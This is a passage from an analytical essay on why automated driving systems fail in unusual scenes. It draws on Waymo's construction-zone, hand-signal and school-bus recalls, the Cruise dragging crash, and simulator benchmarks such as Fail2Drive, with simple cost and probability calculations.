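Mu and colleagues study one simple kind of strange relation, a familiar object in the wrong place. They argue that earlier methods mainly learned to detect unusual textures, so a trash bin in the lane could pass as normal. They moved objects from the background of Cityscapes photographs onto the road, and people removed implausible results, such as floating objects. Adding more than 6,000 of these pictures to the training data raised average precision on a set of road photographs from 92.1 to 94.1 percent.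 The gain is small, and the finished system still raised false alarms for a carriage and for distant mountains. An object's position also doesn't fully determine its meaning, because a traffic cone in a lane may be a lost object or an ordinary sign that the lane is closed.

Models that connect images with language might do better, because text describes many relations that driving data rarely show. Several recent methods use CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, or similar models. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports an average precision of 75 percent on the real Fishyscapes photographs when text prompts describe possible strange objects. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports a gain of 6.4 points over an earlier method on the SegmentMeIfYouCan anomalies. But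 both tests concern strange objects rather than unusual relations. Guillen-Perez reports in *Semantic-Drive* (2025) that CLIP is poor at relations and often fails to distinguish a pedestrian on the sidewalk from one in the lane.

Guillen-Perez tested a system that comes closer to judging whether a whole scene makes sense. An object detector first lists every possible object it finds with at least 15 percent confidence. Several vision-language models then use the list and images from three forward-facing cameras to describe the scene and rate its risk. They must check doubtful detections against the images, for example to see whether a "person" is a poster. Another language model combines their reports, and fixed rules penalize descriptions that mention objects that neither the detector nor the other models support.

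On recordings from the public nuScenes dataset, the system detected 96.6 percent of rare and hazardous situations, compared with 47.5 percent for CLIP. Combining the models' reports also reduced the average error in the risk rating from 1.13 to 0.68 on a scale of 0 to 10.

These results are promising, but they come from one independent researcher. A system can also reach a high detection rate by calling many scenes hazardous, so the value of that rate depends on the false-alarm rate. The rules against invented objects can also flag real ones. If only one model identifies a rare object and the detector misses it, the system marks the object for rejection or human review, even though it could be the kind that matters most.

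Guillen-Perez built the system to find useful training examples in stored recordings, where slow processing does no harm, rather than to respond in a moving car.

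## Closed lanes, hand signals and school buses: known objects in unusual situations

Waymo's driverless cars routinely recognize traffic cones, police officers and school buses. But in 2025 and 2026, some drove between cones into freeway roadwork, some passed stopped school buses, and one started moving after an officer had signaled it to wait. In several of these cases, the software probably identified the objects correctly but misjudged what they meant together or how the car should respond. A detector for unfamiliar objects would not have flagged these scenes.

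### Freeway closures in spring 2026

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, called freeway driving easy to learn but very hard to master (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). The company said at the launch that construction and police activity can differ on freeways.

On April 11, 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned freeway construction zone, and five more cars did the same on April 19. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed, the cars did not recognize the signs, so these may simply be recognition errors. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made the cars more aware of closures. Then, on May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where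 crews were working, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes Elliot Slade, a passenger who rode through a construction zone in May. He remembered seeing construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and said the car sped up. Police chased the car, which eventually left the highway and pulled into a residential neighborhood.

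A module that only checks for free space can easily find a path through a row of cones. US guidance for a 65 mph road lets crews place cones up to 130 feet apart along a closed lane, and a car is only about 6 feet wide. Each cone may be easy to recognize, but the software also has to work out that the cones form a line that continues across the gaps.

Waymo first filed the recall with NHTSA on June 17. It covered 3,871 fifth-generation cars capable of driverless freeway driving. The company began installing new software on June 16 and finished on June 29. It started returning to freeways on June 25, according to the amended filing of July 2, although Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) dates the return to July.

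Waymo designed the update to recognize freeway construction zones better, weigh them more heavily against other hazards, and slow the car when it might already be inside one. Slowing down helps even if the car has made the wrong choice. With the same processing time and braking as in the earlier examples, a car needs about 75 meters to stop from 65 mph but only about 25 meters from 35 mph.

The company also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance and to let remote staff assist more often. Advance notice could have helped in Phoenix, where crews had planned the roadwork, but police often close lanes without notice after a crash.

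### Two ways to choose a closed lane

The filing attributes the May entries to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. A simplified planner illustrates how either error can send a car between cones.

Suppose a car comes up behind a hazard and can either brake hard or move over between two cones. Let p be the software's estimate of the probability that the next lane is closed, C the cost the planner assigns to entering a closed lane, and B the cost it assigns to braking hard. If there are no other costs, the car moves over when

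p · C < B

With C = 100 and B = 20, the car crosses the line of cones only if it estimates the probability of a closure, p, at below 20 percent. If poor recognition lowers p to 10 percent, the expected penalty for moving over is 10, so the car enters the closed lane. The car also moves over if the software estimates p at 95 percent but its developers have set C at only 15, because the expected penalty is then 14.25, which is below B.

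More recordings of roadwork might correct the first error. Correcting the second requires changing the system's priorities. Developers can do this directly in a planner that uses explicit numerical penalties, but an end-to-end model may have no such numbers to adjust, so they would have to change its behavior through training. Waymo has not published how its planner weighs these risks, and the filing does not separate the seven cars by cause.

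### More entries and a freeway ban

Closed-lane incidents continued after the June update. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites Waymo's next filing, which reports eight between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, cited two incidents. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, patrol cars with flashing lights drive slowly ahead of traffic, often weaving across the lanes, to hold it back. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the Waymo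 car to slow it down. According to Rivers, the car had briefly driven onto the shoulder.

Patrol cars and empty lanes are both familiar, but during a traffic break drivers must stay out of the empty lane, even though there may be no cone or sign closing it. An automated vehicle has to infer this rule from how the patrol cars are moving.

On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. The department said the cars posed an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering active construction zones, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, an Associated Press report in The Straits Times. CBS News reports that the DMV also said the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action over the May entries. For the ban to be lifted, Waymo must show that its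 cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The company also stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets, but said it would keep testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

On November 19, Waymo filed a new recall over closed freeway lanes and a second over hand signals, each covering 4,488 vehicles. Rivers reports that, as of November 30, the company was still working on a permanent remedy for the closed-lane problem and was keeping its robotaxis off freeways in the meantime.

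News reports don't always match Waymo's June filing. The filing lists 13 entries: one on April 11, five on April 19 and seven on May 18. CBT News gives eight for April 19. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) calls the November pause the second since the service began, although the filing also mentions restrictions after the April entries. The three cars near Burlingame on November 5 are separate from the three incidents on November 9.

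The June recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation cars that could drive on freeways, whereas the November recalls appear to cover its whole driverless fleet, including sixth-generation cars. The increase from 3,871 recalled vehicles to 4,488 therefore does not mean that the fault spread.

Waymo attributes the entries into closed lanes to unusual circumstances and says they caused no collisions or injuries, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The company called the two recalls "standard steps" in refining the technology, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*.

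The lack of collisions is limited evidence about how dangerous the entries were. If each of the 11 fall entries had independently carried a 20 percent chance of a collision, there would have been about a 9 percent chance of no collisions at all. People may also be working on foot in a closed lane, so a collision there could be far worse than a typical low-speed crash.

### The officer hidden by traffic

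The second November recall followed a crash on May 8, 2026, at a junction where officers were directing traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), an enthusiast site's retelling of the filing, describes what happened. The Waymo car stopped when an officer signaled it to, but cross traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. The junction appeared clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Reuters confirms that the car followed an officer's directions before something temporarily hid the officer.

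The car had therefore detected the officer and interpreted the signal correctly. It probably stopped applying the instruction once it could no longer detect the officer. This resembles the fault in the Tempe crash, where Uber's software stopped using the pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her.

To remember an instruction, the software needs to store more than the latest images. When an officer raises a hand, the software must first decide whether the signal is meant for the car. It must then record which officer gave the order and where the car must wait, and give the order priority over a green light or an apparently empty junction. Hogan points out in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that police sometimes need drivers to set aside the normal traffic rules. Finally, the software must decide when the order has ended, and new observations affect that decision in different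 ways.

| What the car observes | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|
| The officer's hand is still raised | The order stands |
| A passing truck hides the officer | The order stands, because nothing has canceled it |
| Cross traffic is moving through the junction | The order probably stands |
| The officer waves the car forward | The order has ended |
| The officer's position is in full view and empty | The order may have ended; check for other officers and working signals |

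Treating an officer who is hidden from view as absent confuses the second row with the last. The third row may have mattered most in this crash. Officers normally stop traffic in one direction while they let another direction go, so the vehicles that blocked the car's view of the officer were evidence that it should keep waiting.

A little probability can represent the memory. Suppose officers hold traffic for 30 seconds on average, with the same chance of release in every second. If the car sees nothing new for t seconds, the probability that the order still stands is

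P(t) = e^(−t/30)

After a three-second interruption, it is still about 90 percent. Software that looked only at the current image would discard this information.

By the same formula, remembering the order is not enough. If driving off against the order is 100 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should stay until the probability that the order still applies falls to about 1 percent, which takes more than two minutes. If the officer leaves sooner, the car will block traffic needlessly. It therefore needs to look for other signs that the order has ended, such as normal traffic resuming, or ask remote staff.

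The junction also appeared clear while an obstruction hid part of it. The detection rate for a hidden area is zero, so by the formula in the section on bright skies, detecting nothing there does not change the probability that a vehicle is present. A cautious car could have crept forward for a better view, but only after the officer had allowed it to move.

According to AutoSpies, Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September and finished on November 6, six months after the crash. Waymo says the update improves how its cars respond to manual commands at junctions, but fixing this sequence would not show that they can handle a different officer, gesture or obstruction.

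### School buses and conflicting rules

A school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm signals drivers to wait because children may be crossing. In fall 2025, Waymo cars in Austin and Atlanta drove past such buses. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the Austin school district documented 19 cases, including one in which a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road.

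NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles, gives Waymo's explanation. The cars had stopped, or were stopping, for the bus, but Waymo had also designed them to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, the system could treat a waiting car as blocking the bus and drive it on to make room.

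Both rules are sensible, and a person following them would recognize that other vehicles don't need to make room for a bus with its stop arm out. The software applied the less important rule. It already had the feature for priority vehicles before August, but the conflict appeared only when engineers changed the prediction software. Testing the new predictions alone might therefore have missed the problem, even if they were more accurate on average.

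Waymo traced the first known case to September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued before the stop arm had retracted. Its engineers found the fault in October, and the company updated every affected car between November 5 and 17. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to this fault and no collisions. Its count is lower than the Austin district's 19 because Waymo included only citations it linked to this fault, while the district included every illegal pass it had documented.

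BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the district listed at least five violations after Waymo assured it of a fix. Some of those cars may not yet have received the update. But in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, and Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes its finding that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date. The NTSB had opened its own investigation earlier that year.

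The fix may have reduced the rate of illegal passes even though most of them came after it. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, while the new software had been on the road for a year by the time of the inquiry. If there were 20 illegal passes in the first two months and 30 in the next ten months of school, 60 percent would have come after the fix, although the monthly number fell from 10 to 3. Waymo's fleet also grew, so the improvement per mile would be even larger.

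The later violations show that the update left some cases unsolved or that the cars had another fault. NHTSA is trying to identify the causes. Before approving the recall, Waymo's board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, but the filing gives no figures for comparison.

### Flooded lanes and dark traffic signals

In another recall, a Waymo car on a faster road could detect a flooded lane that might be impassable and slow down without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Slowing is sensible for a shallow puddle, but for deep water the software needed to estimate the danger and act on it, as it also needed to do with the pole in the Phoenix alley. Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May 2026 after cars entered flooded streets.

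During San Francisco's power cut in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped in the streets. CBS News mentions this in one line without explaining why they stopped, so it is weak evidence about what the software misunderstood. An unlit traffic signal is still a useful example, because drivers must respond differently to a familiar object. In California, they must treat the junction as an all-way stop. A driverless car that stays put may avoid a collision at the junction, but many cars doing so at once can block traffic.

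### The patrol car in Fairfield

The Waymo cases all involve driverless cars, but a more serious crash at a closed road in Fairfield, California, may have involved driver assistance. Shortly before midnight on October 13, 2026, a Tesla entered a four-lane closure on Interstate 80 and struck a parked Highway Patrol car, seriously injuring the two officers inside. Digital Trends (2026) reports that cones, flares and emergency lights marked the area, where officers were dealing with an earlier fatal crash.

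The 22-year-old driver reportedly told investigators that he was asleep and had Full Self-Driving (FSD) on. Investigators have not independently confirmed that FSD was active, and the Highway Patrol has not released the car's model or software version. The crash is evidence about the software only if FSD was on. In that case, both safeguards at Level 2 failed, because the system did not avoid the patrol car and the driver was not watching.

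In that case, investigators would also need to find out why the car kept going with a sleeping driver. Tesla monitors drivers' eyes and faces mainly with a cabin camera. According to its manual, this monitoring will not activate in poor light or when sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. It is not known whether any of these conditions applied in Fairfield.

Crashes at emergency scenes were already a known problem for Tesla's older system, Autopilot. In August 2021, NHTSA opened an investigation that began with 11 crashes at scenes with warning lights, flares or cones. Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles in December 2023 to strengthen controls against misuse, though it did not agree with the agency's analysis. In April 2024, NHTSA opened another inquiry after finding crashes in cars that had already received the recall update. Autopilot and FSD are different products, so Autopilot's record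 cannot replace the missing evidence about Fairfield.

### Whether roadwork is new or just badly handled

In *Waymo is recalling almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones*, Jacobs treats temporary roadwork as an "edge case", a rare situation at the limits of what a system can handle. Construction zones vary in their signs, cones and lane layouts, and Jacobs argues that people have to use judgment when driving through them. Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana used the same term for an incident in which a car passed a school bus.

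School buses stop many times each school day, and road crews regularly close freeway lanes, so neither situation is rare in the ordinary sense. The Phoenix closures were planned, and Waymo had mentioned freeway construction as a distinct challenge when it launched the service. By October 2026, its engineers also had 13 recorded entries from the spring to learn from.

The best argument for calling some of these scenes novel is that their combinations of features may be new. If there are 20 common closure layouts, 15 kinds of nearby hazard and 10 combinations of light and traffic, a car could encounter 3,000 different scenes. Many of them could be missing from the training data even though every part is common. The May entries fit this explanation if the cars moved toward the cones because of another hazard. Traffic breaks are also less common than lane closures, and some human drivers will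 never have encountered one.

But the same reasoning can make any drive novel, because no two streets have exactly the same traffic. Variations that one rule covers are the same kind of situation. A driver does not need to have seen a particular row of cones to know that the lane behind it is closed. If a system needs separate examples of many layouts to learn that rule, the layouts may be out-of-distribution for the software without being a new kind of situation.

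Most of these failures are therefore better described as the software mishandling common situations. They give little support to the first premise of the central argument, that roads keep producing new kinds of situation. The repeated freeway entries fit the second premise better, that learned systems are reliable only near their training data, because the June fix did not work at every later closure. But this interpretation is uncertain because the causes of the fall incidents are unpublished, and badly chosen priorities could have produced the same behavior in a scene the software understood well.

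The number of incidents also overstates how many different scenes the cars failed to handle. Of the 24 entries in Waymo's two filings, 15 happened on three dates, April 19, May 18 and November 9. Several cars with the same software probably came to the same closure and made the same mistake. Waymo has not published how many closures its cars handled correctly. It also expanded its California service area in August, so the fall entries may reflect more driving as well as an incomplete fix.

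## Detecting an obstacle without stopping for it

Waymo's software detected the pole in the Phoenix alley, and the car hit it anyway. A crash like this does not show how much the unfamiliar part of the scene contributed, because there is no matching run in which the same car meets an ordinary obstacle in the same alley. Researchers can make that comparison in a simulator, as Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz did for seven driving models in *Fail2Drive* (2026).

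### One hundred pairs of routes

Fail2Drive runs in CARLA, an open-source simulator that many academic groups use. The test is closed-loop, meaning that the system's actions change what it encounters next. It has 100 pairs of routes, averaging 219 meters, in a large simulated town. One route in each pair is an ordinary drive or a standard CARLA situation of a kind familiar from the models' training. The other has the same location and traffic but adds or changes one element, such as having an animal cross the road instead of a pedestrian. Developers may not train their models on the altered routes.

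The benchmark uses two scores from earlier CARLA tests. The driving score (DS) multiplies the percentage of the route that the car completes by a penalty for each infraction. If a collision carries a penalty of 0.6, for example, a car that hits something once and still reaches the end scores 60. The success rate (SR) is stricter, because it counts only the routes that the car completes cleanly. Gerstenecker and colleagues combine the two in a harmonic mean:

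HM = 2 · DS · SR / (DS + SR)

This combined score stays close to the lower of the two, so a model cannot score well by finishing many routes with collisions. Drops between familiar and altered routes are given as a percentage of the result on familiar routes. For example, the success rate of the model SimLingo fell from 79.3 percent to 55.0 percent, which is a drop of 24.3 percentage points, or 30.6 percent.

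A rule-based program that reads the true position of everything from the simulator also drove the routes. It completed 95.3 percent of the altered routes cleanly, so nearly all of them can be solved. But Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended its rules to handle the new scenarios, so it is not comparable to a driver who meets the hazards for the first time.

### How far the scores fell

The success rate of the seven learned models fell by 22.8 percent on average, and their combined score by 16.3 percent. The table shows the four strongest models and the expert.

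| Model | What it receives | Success rate, familiar routes | Success rate, altered routes | Fall in combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 15.1% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | 23.1% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | 16.5% |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | 25.0% |
| Rule-based expert | True object positions | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.7% |

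The other three models completed only 36 to 52 percent of the familiar routes, so they had less to lose.

The altered routes cover 17 classes of scenario in four groups, and the size of the fall depended heavily on the group.

| What the car has to do | Examples | Average fall in combined score, four strongest models |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore something irrelevant | Roadwork beside the road; a picture of a child on a bus stop | 4.4% |
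| Slow down or stop for an altered object | An animal crossing; a partly covered stop sign; a car braking without brake lights | 7.2% |
| Steer around an altered obstacle | A car parked at an odd angle; roadwork without its warning sign | 33.6% |
| Do something that training rarely or never showed | Wait at a blocked road; follow people who are walking in the lane | 53.6% |

The models generalized fairly well at slowing for something ahead. Three of the four still stopped correctly at altered stop signs. SimLingo's stopping errors rose from 6 to 33 percent of these scenarios, but it still recognized the signs and erred only by stopping too far from the line. An animal's shape affected how TransFuser++ and HiP-AD reacted. Both were more likely to react correctly to deer and zebras, which have long, upright legs like a person's, than to pigs and crocodiles.

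In the last group, models that were good at following a lane kept following it. When a group of people walked ahead in the lane, SimLingo's combined score dropped from 98.5 to 19.7, and it hit someone in 87 percent of the runs. SimLingo's text descriptions of the scene often mentioned a car or cyclist that wasn't there.

However, the gap between 7.2 and 53.6 percent overstates the effect of novelty. Altered routes with an animal crossing the road are compared with familiar routes where a pedestrian crosses, so both contain a hazard, but blocked routes are compared with the same road with nothing on it. Part of the larger fall therefore comes from adding a hazard to an empty road, not from the hazard being unfamiliar.

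### A wall across the road

In the hardest scenario, a large wall blocks the road for 60 seconds before the simulator removes it. The car only has to stop and wait. Each of the four models' combined scores fell from about 100 on the empty road to 0 with the wall.

On four of the five wall routes, the wall has a life-size picture of a road on it, much like the one in Mark Rober's test. At one of these walls, SimLingo planned a path along the pictured road and identified a vehicle in the picture. The pictures cannot fully explain the failures, because a model with a combined score of 0 completed none of the wall routes cleanly, including the fifth, where the wall has a brick texture. In another run, SimLingo did react to a wall, but it tried to change lanes to get around it and crashed.

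### Why PlanT 2.0 and TransFuser++ kept going

In a related scenario, trucks, vans or hay bales fill the whole road. PlanT 2.0's combined score fell by 69.5 percent there, more than any other model's. The simulator gives PlanT 2.0 the true position of every object, so a missed detection cannot explain the drop.

The likelier explanation is that PlanT 2.0 never learned to stop for an obstacle that blocks the road. Every obstacle in its training scenarios left room to pass, so it had no examples of a car waiting at a blocked road. It also seems to base its maneuvers on the objects that usually accompany them, rather than on whether the road ahead is clear. Its combined score in one roadwork scenario fell from 100 to 0 when Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the traffic cones but left the large warning sign in place. In another scenario, it made a wide evasive maneuver in response to a single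 mailbox on the center line, probably because the mailbox stood where a cone would in a standard roadwork scene.

TransFuser++ failed in two ways. At one blocked road, it detected a vehicle but still planned to continue at full speed, much as PlanT 2.0 did. With unfamiliar obstacles, the lidar points clearly showed something in the lane, but the network put no box around it. The network had learned to respond to the shapes in its training data. When the researchers removed the main warning sign from a roadwork scene, the network's combined score dropped from 33 to 0.

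Of the four models, TransFuser++ had the smallest drop on blocked roads, 26.7 percent, and the best combined score when unfamiliar obstacles stood in the lane, though that score was only 23. Its lidar may have helped, but the model also differs from the others in design and training.

Based on these results, Geiger warned that "what looks like strong benchmark performance may just be strong memorization" (quoted in Landymore, *Mowing Down Simulated Elephants Could Help Self-Driving Cars Prepare For the Chaos*).

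### Later models

Newer models complete more of the altered routes. Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BLUE*, list results for five of them, including their own.

| Model | Success rate, familiar routes | Success rate, altered routes | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLUE | 84.0% | 59.0% | 29.8% |
| AlignDrive | 75.7% | 62.7% | 17.2% |
| BevAD | 83.3% | 68.7% | 17.6% |
| TFv6 | 93.3% | 70.7% | 24.3% |
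| BridgeDrive | 95.0% | 75.0% | 21.1% |

The newer models generally drive better than the original seven, but most of them lose about as large a share of their success when the scene changes. The average fall is 22.0 percent, almost the same as for the original seven. BridgeDrive, the best of the newer models, fails on one in four altered routes, compared with one in 20 familiar routes.

Further training can reduce particular failures. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) describes a model trained partly on situations it encountered while driving, including the moments before another driver would have had to take over. The model stopped at fully blocked roads, which its training had not included, while SimLingo often drove into the obstacle. Its success rate on the altered routes was about 11 points higher than SimLingo's.

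Another approach is to leave the model unchanged and check its commands against written rules. Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, added such a guard to TFv6. One of its rules looks for solid objects along the path that the model plans to take, using radar as well as the model's own detections, so it can react to an object that fits no category. For several hazards, the guard works out the highest speed from which the car can still stop in the available distance d at braking rate a:

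v_stop = √(2·a·d)

A car braking at 5 m/s² can stop within 20 meters if it is traveling at no more than about 14 m/s (51 km/h). If the car is going faster, the guard replaces the model's command with braking.

With the guard, TFv6's success rate on the altered routes rose from 70.7 to 81.3 percent, and collisions with pedestrians fell from 6.3 to 3.0 percent of routes. But the car also drove too slowly on more routes, 92 percent instead of 72, and its success rate on familiar routes fell slightly, from 93.3 to 92.3 percent. The researchers ran the guarded version themselves but took the unguarded scores from the public leaderboard, so some of the difference may come from variation between runs. In one run, the guard stopped the car before a painted wall because the simulated radar detected it, but real radar might not detect a wall made of foam and fabric.

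The guard cannot find a way around an obstacle. When the model planned a path into the oncoming lane, the guard could only stop the car, and the time ran out.

### When pushing through earns more than stopping

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues point out that the driving score can rank a car that crashes late in its route above one that stops early. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, measured this in CARLA by moving two parked cars closer together until they blocked the road. At the same closed gap and traffic settings, TFv6 stopped and scored 39.1, while BridgeDrive pushed past the cars and scored 54.5.

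Across four widths too narrow to drive through safely, TFv6 and TransFuser++ stopped in all 12 of their runs, while BridgeDrive and SimLingo never stopped. SimLingo's average score on these widths was 52.2, higher than that of any model that stopped every time. BridgeDrive averaged 36.1, so failing to stop does not always lead to a high score. BridgeDrive nevertheless has the highest success rate of the five later models on Fail2Drive, so a model can rank high on a leaderboard without having learned to stop.

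Stopping doesn't prove that a model has understood the scene either. TFv6 failed to pass in 20 of 36 runs with a vending machine and two bins near an open road, including runs in which nothing stuck out into its lane. When it had to turn left across oncoming traffic, it waited at only 6 of the 29 gaps that were too short, while the rule-based expert waited at 13.

Bulat and colleagues also ran one simulation twice with identical settings and got driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2, because the simulator's physics diverged after a collision. Small differences between models on Fail2Drive, where each model drives every route three times, may therefore mean little.

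### Hazards added to real recordings

CARLA's images look artificial, so a model could fail there for reasons that wouldn't matter on a real road. For *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) avoided this by editing recordings of real drives. They inserted a standing pedestrian, a crossing pedestrian or a stationary car where the recorded car would be half a second to two seconds later. Apart from adding the object's shadow, they left the rest of the image unchanged, so any change in a model's planned path came from the inserted object.

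An ordinary object detector found the inserted objects in 99.3 percent of the edited front-camera images. The six driving models tested are recent networks built on models that handle images and text or on models that generate video. Showing them the object raised the share of safe plans by less than 6 percentage points in every condition for four of the six. Alpamayo 1.5, an Nvidia model that writes out its reasoning before it plans, improved the most. With a standing pedestrian two seconds ahead, its share of safe plans rose by 36 points, but 62 percent of its plans were still unsafe.

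The written reasoning of Alpamayo 1.5 and its successor usually mentioned the inserted pedestrian, but the models mostly planned to drive on. With stationary cars, the failure began in the reasoning itself, which described the car as stationary in only a third of cases for one model and a quarter for the other. Theodoridis and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to treat a car ahead as moving.

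The test scored a single plan from each model over four seconds, so a model that would have braked harder a moment later got no credit for it. However, many of the plans barely changed in response to the hazards. After brief extra training on edited scenes, ReCogDrive, one of the weakest models, braked hard for hazards, including kinds of object left out of that training. The training changed only the part of the network that produces the path, so the rest of the network must already have been extracting enough information about the hazards.

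### What the tests show about vehicles on the road

Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that their simulation results carry over directly to real roads, but they do argue that robustness in the CARLA simulator is necessary for robustness in the real world. That is true at most for models that learned to drive in CARLA. A commercial system trained on real roads might do badly in the simulator because the images are artificial, and still recognize a hay bale on a highway.

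The research models also learned from a small set of scenarios with few kinds of object. Waymo and Tesla have recorded vastly more driving, and both have encountered blocked roads before. Commercial driverless cars also supplement their learned parts with maps, separate safety checks and remote staff, while most of the Fail2Drive models drive without any of these additions. The benchmark results therefore cannot give a failure rate for any vehicle on the road. No human drivers took the test, so it does not show how people would have handled the same wall.

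For these research models, the results strongly support the premise that learned systems are reliable only near their training data. They also support the central argument's unstated assumption that a vehicle that misreads a scene will act badly in it, because the models usually continued along the lane in unfamiliar scenes instead of slowing or waiting. Whether this assumption also holds for a commercial driverless car depends on its fallback.

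### Stopping, pulling over and asking a person

A driverless car's fallback can be to stop in its lane, pull over or ask a remote person what to do next.

Stopping in the lane is quick and requires little knowledge of the scene, but its safety depends on the traffic behind. A following driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 26 meters to stop from 25 mph and about 104 meters from 65 mph. On a city street, most drivers will see the stationary car in time. If a freeway bend limits the view to 80 meters, a driver following at 65 mph will hit the car unless they steer around it. A stationary car is also dangerous on a railroad crossing and can delay a fire engine on a narrow street.

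Pulling over clears the lane, but the software has to find a free space at the roadside and make sure that nobody is in the way. If the car has to pull over because the software has misread the scene, the same error can make pulling over dangerous.

Remote assistance usually starts when the car's software cannot resolve a situation. The car stops or slows down and sends camera images to an operations center, often with a specific question, such as whether a lane is closed. A remote worker answers the question, chooses among possible routes or marks a path. The car then follows the suggestion while its software continues to steer, brake and check for obstacles. In remote driving, by contrast, a person steers the car over a data link.

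Remote help is too slow for emergencies. A car at 65 mph travels 87 meters in three seconds, and a worker hardly has time to look at the images in that interval. Remote help also depends on the software detecting a problem. If the software classifies a closed lane as open with high confidence, as may have happened in some of Waymo's cars, it won't request help.

The number of workers also limits the system. Suppose 1,000 cars each send one request for help an hour, and each request takes a worker one minute. On average, about 17 workers are busy at any moment. If a power cut knocks out the traffic signals and every car sends a request every five minutes, the fleet needs 200 workers. Something like this happened in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo said its cars could treat dark signals as all-way stops but sometimes requested confirmation, and that a spike in these requests caused delays.

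### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

The most serious known failure of a fallback involved a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. On the night of October 2, 2023, a woman was crossing Fifth Street at Market Street in San Francisco against the signal. A human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car in the next lane.

The Cruise car braked but had almost no time to slow down. It had slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph when it hit the pedestrian, according to Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise's lawyers. If the car took half a second to process what it detected and then braked at 7 m/s², it would have needed about 9 meters to stop. It ran over her and then stopped.

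Cruise's software chose its fallback response to a collision partly by the type of impact. The car should have stayed where it was, but the software classified the collision as a side impact, so it tried to pull over. The car moved about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, and dragged the woman beneath it before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries.

Pulling over after a minor side impact is reasonable because it clears the road for other traffic. The maneuver was dangerous here because the software had misidentified the collision. Cruise told NHTSA in its recall filing that the fault could occur when a pedestrian was low on the ground in the car's path. Exponent found that the woman's feet and lower legs were visible in a side camera from the impact to the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them.

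Even without that camera, the available data justified caution. A person had been directly ahead, a collision had followed, and the sensors no longer detected her anywhere around the car. The most dangerous explanation was that she was underneath it. Software can infer this only if it keeps a record of a person it can no longer detect, as with the officer hidden by traffic.

The decision to move can be written as a comparison of costs. Let q be the probability that someone is under the car, H the cost of moving if so, and S the cost of blocking the lane until somebody has checked. Moving has the lower expected cost only when

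q < S / H

If dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking the lane for a few minutes, the car should move only if it can reliably estimate the probability of dragging someone at below 0.01 percent. It cannot do that after hitting a pedestrian who has disappeared from view. Cruise's remote staff could have looked at the camera images, but the software started the pull-over without waiting for them.

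Exponent judged that an attentive human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and investigated before driving on. Exponent didn't test this, but it is plausible, since a driver doesn't need to have run someone over before to know that a person who has vanished in front of the car may be under it. Not every driver acts on such knowledge, however; the driver of the Nissan left the scene.

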